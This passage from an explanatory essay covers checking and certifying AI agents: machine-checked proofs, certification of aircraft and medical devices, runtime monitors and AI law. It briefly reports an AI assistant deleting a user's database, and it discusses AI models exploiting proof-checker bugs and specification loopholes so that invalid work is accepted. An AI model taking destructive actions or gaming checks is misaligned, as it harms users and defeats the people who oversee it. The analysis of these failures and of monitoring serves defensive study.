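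Noticing the error is probably the harder part. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with faults such as tool timeouts, which return an error message, but a wrong figure copied from a web page produces no message. On GAIA, recent agents were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures after finishing, which suggests that they may also miss such errors while working. Errors are easier to notice in programming, because an agent can run tests on its code.

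Some errors can't be repaired even if the agent notices them at once. Replit's assistant, for example, could not restore the database it had deleted just by recognising its mistake. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 steps in a job are irreversible, and the agent has a 1% chance of error on each. It will make at least one irreversible mistake in about 5% of jobs, however well it repairs errors in the other 995 steps. Asking a person to approve the five irreversible steps would take little time, provided the agent can identify them.

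## Proofs and programs written by AI and checked by machine

An agent that writes software can catch some of its own errors by running tests, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. In mathematics, and for some programs, a machine can check a complete proof instead. Output that passes this check can be far more reliable than the model that wrote it.

### How a proof checker works

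Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. A user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has to justify every step from the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This usually takes too many steps for people to check by hand.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts with *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Substitution gives *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b*, and the distributive law turns this into 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a rule or a theorem it has already accepted. If the proof has 2*ab* instead of 2(*a* + *b*), no rule produces that line and the checker rejects the proof.

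Only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, has to check proofs correctly. Other parts help users find steps and fill in details, but in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), stresses that the kernel must reject bad proofs without relying on those parts. So it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote a proof, or how many attempts failed first. Leroy described the same arrangement for compilers, in which a checker that has been proved correct checks the output of an unproved translator.

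Writing formal proofs used to be slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic reports that in 2026 a team of agents running a general-purpose model wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks.

### A model that is right once in 50 tries

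Suppose that each proof a model writes has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, independently of the others. Anyone who accepts its first attempt will get a wrong proof 98% of the time. With a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong proof, the user can discard the failures and try again. The chance of having a proof after *n* tries is

1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of finding at least one correct proof is 64% after 50 tries, 95% after 150 and 99% after 228. Some users will wait a long time, but none will get a wrong proof. Pass@k is the right measure of an agent for this kind of work because one success is enough.

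If the checker can err, the model's quality matters again. If the checker accepted one in every 1,000 wrong proofs, about 5% of the accepted proofs from this model would be wrong. If the model were right only once in 50,000 tries, the accepted proofs would include about 50 wrong ones for every right one.

If a proof checker rejects 500 attempted proofs in a row, the statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the model to prove.

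### Three results from 2026

In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general language model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere never sends two points to the same place. This is true with one variable, because a formula with a constant non-zero slope, such as 3*x* + 1, is a straight line that never takes the same value twice.

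Alpöge's map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, yet sends three different points to the same point, according to Fortune (2026). A person or an ordinary algebra program can check this by computing one determinant and substituting three points, so nobody has to trust the model or even a proof checker. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

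The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which needed a long proof, concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is how much the value tends to change when that bit flips. The conjecture states that if *d* is small and the value varies noticeably across inputs, at least one bit has a noticeable influence, even if there are billions of bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out a class of quantum speedups on random data that most researchers already doubted were possible.

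PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announces that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof. Lean checked a complete formal version. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the argument and rewrote it around four main steps for other researchers, with help from Anthropic's public models.

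Lean can also accept a proof before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. Some came with Lean certificates, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

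Anthropic published the third result, a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, on December 2. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Some operators map a smaller flat slice of the space into itself, as a globe's rotation does with its axis. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, has a closed slice of this kind other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a bounded operator that has no such slice.

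Experts had made mistakes on both of the longer problems. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of his conjecture, but the proof turned out to be wrong. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that two mathematicians announced in 2013 that every such operator has an invariant subspace, then withdrew their paper after a gap was found within days.

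For the new counterexample, Lean accepted a proof with no gaps that used only the three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted the main theorems. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the written argument. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine compared the written argument with the Lean version. A separate document lists small differences between the two, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate.

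Outsiders then examined the formal statement. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes rebuilding the proof and running it through three checkers. The auditors traced each term in the statement back to its definition and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, not a broader class of spaces for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. They also deleted the requirement that the slices be closed, which makes the theorem false, and the proof correctly failed.

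### Programs with proofs

The same method works for software when somebody can state exactly what a program should do. A file compression program, for example, can be required to compress files so that decompressing them returns the originals. Lean (2026) gives a formal version of this requirement for zlib, a common compression format, that covers every file up to a chosen size. However, a compressor that left every file unchanged would meet the requirement without saving any space.

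A proved program can still fail outside the part its proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes testing a verified version of zlib with generated inputs. Testing exposed a way to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program relies on. Testers had found the same pattern in CompCert, whose errors came from its unproved front end.

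A more ambitious example is con-leche, a new kernel for Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude models wrote the program and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Consistent means, roughly, that the kernel can't accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the consistency proof is free of contradictions. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

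Con-leche still depends on two other programs. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche relies partly on the program it is meant to back up. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both languages' compilers contain the same bug.

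Con-leche shows that AI can write a substantial verified program, but a single success under an expert's supervision is little evidence of how often a model would succeed alone.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what its author meant. The mathematics blog post Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple case. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a natural way to write it in Lean is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

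*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful and would correctly accept a one-line disproof. Someone who read only the theorem's name might then conclude that Fermat was wrong.

Another risk is that the formal theorem covers less than the paper. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Xena adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the danger is mainly to readers who assume "checked in Lean" covers the whole paper.

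The difficulty of checking a statement has little to do with the length of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a tool called a comparator confirmed that the statement in Anthropic's 13-million-line proof matches the one in Mathlib. By contrast, Xena estimates that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of algebraic structures, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Anyone who wants to know what the computer has proved must check those lines or trust someone who has checked them.

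Matching statements is not always enough either. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* warns about challenges that let the solver fill in a definition. For example, someone might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a blank in "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if ___". The solver is supposed to enter "true" or "false" but can enter "the Riemann hypothesis" instead. The proof is then trivial but valid, so a person or another program has to inspect the answer.

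Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program halts. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to methods that must work in every case, and it doesn't rule out an expert translating a particular theorem correctly. They also show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The mismatch matters to anyone building on the written argument, but if the formal statement is right, an accepted Lean proof establishes the theorem even when its argument differs from the written one.

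### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive integer, you always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura.

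The proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the copy of nanoda used was a week old and contained a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore add protection, although Kumar's case shows that two checkers can fail on the same proof.

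A bug that honest authors would almost never trigger becomes more serious when a model searches for anything the checker will accept. The Go attackers found KataGo's weakness with rings through a similar search. Kumar cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends building them in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.

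### When breadth costs nothing in trust

A model's breadth does not reduce trust in its accepted answers if the check is sound, takes little effort, and is complete enough to be useful. Claude Fable 5's Jacobian counterexample is no harder to check than one from a program that does only algebra, even though the model can also write poems and plan holidays.

Checking a long proof can take a lot of computing power and memory. Xena reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that compiling it succeeded only after the company lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A checker must also accept enough correct work. One that rejects nine in ten correct proofs would raise the average number of tries the model in the example needs from 50 to 500.

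Most work has no specification that a program could check it against. Suppose an agent buys a used car for $8,500 for someone who set a limit of $9,000. A program can confirm that the agent kept to the limit, but it can't determine whether the seller would have taken $8,000. In medicine, a program can check that a dose falls within published limits, but not whether the patient needs the drug at all, which is the kind of question on which MYCIN's evaluators disagreed.

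## Certifying a general agent

If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, nobody needs to certify the model that wrote it. The European Union's aviation safety agency similarly suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs (EASA, 2026). Few agents do work that can be checked this completely, so a certifier usually has to judge the agent itself. Certifiers normally judge a system for a particular purpose.

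### Aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assumes that engineers can write down what a program should do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why neural networks do not fit this method. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers cannot match a requirement to particular weights. Engineers also normally measure how much of a program their tests have run, because a low figure shows that they have missed something. They lose this warning with a neural network, because every input passes through all its neurons and a single test can give 100%.

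In its 2024 guidance, EASA describes a replacement called learning assurance. The applicant has to show that the training data are correct and representative, that the network performs well on new data, and that it copes with all foreseeable conditions within an operational domain the applicant has declared. The agency suggests questions for applicants, including what task the system supports, where its domain ends and what it should not be used for. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest draft guidance, explains that the domain serves as a "proxy" for tracing requirements. Engineers may not know which rule produced an output, but they can tell whether the system was operating in the declared conditions when it produced it.

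Regulators also restrict how much can depend on a network. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said in 2024 that it would not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a draft international standard, ED-324, covers only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard's target publication date as December 31, 2026.

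The US regulator, the FAA, prefers to learn from individual applications. One was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Its design assurance level is D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Even for this network, Collins and the FAA had to agree on a new way to show compliance.

EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September 2026 the agency still had to respond to public comments, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to different parts of aviation. The draft guidance that EASA released in June 2026 also covers operations with no person present. According to mefby, the guidance would lower the required assurance by one level, allowing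 somewhat weaker verification, if an AI system demonstrably made flying safer overall. This reduction would never apply where a failure could be catastrophic.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from intended use. It has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through a procedure called 510(k). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one in intended use, technology and tested performance.

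Foundation models complicate this because one model can be used in many devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks for advice but sets no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the FDA's approach, manufacturers would have to evaluate each finished device, whatever model it contains. A model's developer could file information about the model for manufacturers to cite, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use.

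One language model product seems to have fitted into the existing system. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it called the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a language model. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) dates the clearance to December 2025 and describes the product as software for managing type 2 diabetes. According to Topflight Apps, a software company, the FDA placed it in an existing category for drug-dose calculators, and the model gives instructions only within limits a doctor has set.

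Other sources dispute that this has happened. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device, and MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. The sources may disagree about whether a dose calculator counts as a generative AI device if it communicates with users through a language model.

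### Systems with no intended use

Aviation and medicine treat a system without a declared use in opposite ways. An airline can't install unapproved flight equipment, which rules out a system with no declared function. EASA's June draft, as mefby quotes it, says that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft allows for today's language models, but only in specific jobs and with strict limits on how critical those jobs are.

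In US medicine, software normally counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells a chatbot as an all-purpose assistant may therefore need no FDA review, even if thousands of people ask it about insulin. Selling the same model as a diabetes adviser does require review, so the broader product gets less scrutiny even when patients ask both the same question. The FDA lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

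In its announcement of the paper, the FDA also raised the idea of a "competency assessment", which comes closer to approving a device for a broad range of uses. The assessment is loosely inspired by how doctors train and qualify. The device would take benchmark tests and then undergo clinical confirmation before it reached patients. Medical boards examine doctors on a sample of questions, then license them to treat conditions the exam didn't cover. This works partly because a doctor who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that this assumption holds poorly for language models, so examiners would learn less about a model than about a doctor from an exam of the same length.

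Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an airline wants a general agent to decide refund claims and pay them without human approval. The airline will tolerate fewer than one harmful refund (a payment to somebody who is owed nothing) in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30,000 trials without a harmful refund.

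If an expert needs five minutes to check each decision, reviewing 30,000 trials takes 2,500 hours. The airline also has to repeat the trials whenever the developer changes the model, so with six updates a year it would need about eight full-time reviewers.

The required reliability may also be out of reach. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), to which Rabanser and Kapoor contributed, estimates that autonomous agents in critical domains will need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. It concludes that no agent came close in early 2026. It also describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. At least two of those decisions are wrong under any refund policy.

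Refunds are a convenient example because the money is easy to count. They are much less dangerous than flight controls or insulin, though, and no regulator currently certifies agents that issue them.

### Approving one use at a time

The approach closest to current practice is to approve the agent for one narrowly defined job. For the airline, this might be refunding cancelled flights, up to $400, to the original payment card. Testers can write a precise specification because the airline's records show whether the flight left and what the customer paid.

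Radiology companies have already brought a foundation model to market in this way. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* describes how Aidoc won clearance in December 2024 for a tool that flags rib fractures, and later called it the first tool derived from its foundation model. A tool for tears in the aorta followed, and by early 2026 the FDA had cleared tools covering up to 11 conditions at once.

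The amount of testing grows with each added use. With 50 kinds of claim, the airline could need as many as 1.5 million trials, unless it can show that the claims depend on shared skills.

Approval also covers only the listed uses, while much of a general agent's value comes from handling requests that nobody expected. A claim from a passenger whose flight turned back because of a volcanic eruption may fit none of the 50 categories. The approved agent should pass the claim to a person, but the model inside it can try to answer almost any request, so the agent needs a safeguard to stop the model from handling the claim itself.

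### Putting a verified monitor around the model

Ordinary code can enforce such limits even if engineers don't trust the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and that they can't get this for machine learning. They would treat the model as untrusted and surround it with simpler components that check it. The innermost of these may also use AI, but the final check would be conventional software that engineers can fully assure. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's actions during use and can block them. Floridi also discusses hybrid designs as a response to the trade-off he proposed, and his case for them does not depend on his formula.

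The airline's monitor could be a short program between the agent and the payment system. It would confirm that the booking exists, that the refund is no larger than the fare, that nobody has refunded the booking before, and that the money goes back to the original card. It could also cap refunds at $400 each and $20,000 per day in total. An engineer could prove that the program follows these rules for every input.

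If staff review the accounts once a week, the agent can't lose more than $140,000 between reviews. That guarantee holds from the first day and after every model update, and it requires no trials of the agent.

But the agent can still make wrong decisions under the cap. It could pay $400 to 50 undeserving customers a day and turn away every deserving one. Code can check the amount and the card, but it may not be able to determine whether a doctor's letter justifies an exception.

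The airline could add a second AI model to judge such claims. If the agent proposes a harmful refund in 1 of every 100 claims, the second model has to block 99% of those proposals to meet the target. Testers could show that it does with about 300 harmful proposals, provided it blocks them all. But the agent has to handle about 30,000 ordinary claims to make that many, the same number of trials as without the second model. Testers can invent harmful proposals to speed this up, but the invented ones may be easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes. The two models may also fail on the same cases, as language models from different developers did on the hardest questions in medical genetics.

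Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that their method is weakest for general agents. They write that correctness is hard to specify or check for these agents' work, so any checker will probably need AI too. They still see no alternative to external checks, and call for checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

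A refund monitor has an advantage over a monitor in a driverless car because it reads exact entries in a database, while the car's monitor has to recognise pedestrians, which itself takes machine learning. But the refund monitor only works if every harmful action has to pass through it. An agent that can't pay a refund can still promise one in a message. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, and a cap in the payment software would not have prevented the advice.

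### Building broad ability from narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could come to do almost any task as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job, rather than as a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. If a service were missing, other services would help developers build it.

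An airline that followed this design could divide refund work among four services. One would read the customer's message and identify the booking, another would apply the fare rules, a third would calculate the amount and a fourth would write the reply. Each would have a much clearer specification than "handle refunds fairly". The services that apply the fare rules and calculate the amount could be ordinary programs that engineers prove correct, much as Leroy's team proved its compiler one pass at a time. None of the four would need access to email, the web and the payment system at once.

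However, dividing the work can increase the amount of testing needed. If a mistake by any of the four services can cause a harmful refund, each may fail at most once in 40,000 claims to keep the total below one in 10,000. That takes 120,000 clean trials per service, or 480,000 in total. Proving two of the services correct would reduce the total to 120,000, still four times the 30,000 needed to test the whole agent. The airline could offset some of this extra testing by reusing the message-reading service in its rebooking system, where the earlier tests would still count if customers wrote in a similar way.

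A harder problem is deciding which services to call and in what order. The airline can fix the order in advance for familiar claims but not for the volcano passenger's, and a component that plans a response to any claim is itself a general agent. Services can also produce a bad result together even when each does its job, as in Pan and colleagues' example of the outdated maintenance procedure. Competition may also discourage this design. GPT-4 beat specialised models in finance and medicine, and companies that find a single general model cheaper and better will be reluctant to replace it with dozens of narrow ones.

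### Widening permissions as evidence builds up

Waymo started in one area and expanded as it gained experience, and an airline could expand an agent's authority to pay refunds in the same way. At first the agent would only propose refunds, and staff would make the decisions. EASA's draft guidance has a similar idea, "shadow operations", which let a system gather data from real conditions, according to mefby. If the proposals were good enough, the agent could pay refunds of up to $50 without staff approval, then up to $200, then up to $400.

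Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report explains how a small amount of testing could eventually support a very demanding target. An aircraft system may need to run for 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a catastrophic failure over the whole life of the fleet, but in the first year, with few aircraft flying, confidence in 10<sup>5</sup> hours might be enough. If engineers already have grounds for, say, 95% confidence that the system contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure can justify expecting another 10*n*. They would then need only 10<sup>4</sup> hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. A first year without a failure would justify confidence in 10<sup>6</sup> hours for the second, and so on.

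The factor of ten comes from the initial confidence, which engineers get by understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers may not be able to reach this confidence for AI systems. Nobody could claim to be 95% sure that a refund agent has no faults. Without that confidence, 30,000 clean refunds support only about even odds that the next 30,000 will be clean.

Evidence from use also accumulates more slowly than it seems to. Customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund but rarely when it wrongly pays one, so the airline has to look for wrongly paid refunds itself. If staff audit a random 5% of decisions, auditing 30,000 refunds requires 600,000 in total, which takes about 20 months at 1,000 a day. The developer will almost certainly have changed the model by then. A good record with $50 refunds also may not carry over to $400 refunds, because larger sums attract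 more determined fraudsters.

The Princeton response recommends setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment, and re-evaluating the agent regularly. It would hold agents that act alone to a higher standard than those whose work a person approves. Human approval is a weak safeguard if it becomes a habit, as supervision can for drivers of automated cars. EASA likewise says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

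The FDA is considering a version of gradual approval. Covington reports that the agency is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. Gradual approval suits refunds better than medicine, because the airline can work out what its early mistakes cost and usually try to recover the money.

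This approach combines the most naturally with a monitor of those discussed so far. The monitor limits how much harm the agent can do at each stage, and the record from that stage is the evidence for raising the limit.

### Auditing the developer

An auditor could examine the company that makes the model instead of the model or its uses. A company with good testing, security and incident reporting is likely to make better products, including ones for uses that no regulator has considered. Such an audit doesn't lapse every time the company releases an update, and it can cover models that the company uses internally and never sells.

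In 2017, the FDA began a precertification pilot for medical software to see whether companies with a record of good development practice could bring products to market with less review. The agency concluded in 2022 that such a system would need new legislation.

A well-run company can still make an unreliable product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft aviation standard emphasises the development process at the expense of testing the finished network. For a general model, the auditor also examines only part of the system. The airline writes the refund policy, connects the agent to the payment system and sets the cap, so even an excellent audit of OpenAI would provide little evidence of how often this agent pays the wrong people. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulation to focus on the deployed system and its context, not just the model.

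### What the law requires of general models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses and for models. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, and systems for these uses must be accurate and robust enough for their intended purpose. An airline's refund agent would probably not be on the list. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

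The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks, so it covers systems with no single intended use. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern large-scale harm, and none sets a maximum error rate for ordinary work.

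Three US states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares their main requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

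| Rules | Main requirements | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Accuracy and robustness for the intended purpose | Reliability in a declared use |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents for every model, and risk evaluations and incident reports for the most capable | Process and severe risk |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Process and severe risk |
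| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Process and severe risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Mainly process |

The state laws target disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a refund agent wrongly paid $200 to each of a million customers, the loss would be $200 million, a fifth of the damage threshold.

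Developers have also begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks, although Anthropic chose METR and banks don't choose their examiners. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions.

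OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that evaluate models or study their inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors have no power to certify, but they can see models and internal practices that outside testers can't. They could also measure reliability, as METR already does in part with its 80% time horizons. But the refund agent needs 99.99% reliability, and its results depend on the airline's policy, payment system and customers, which only the airline can test.
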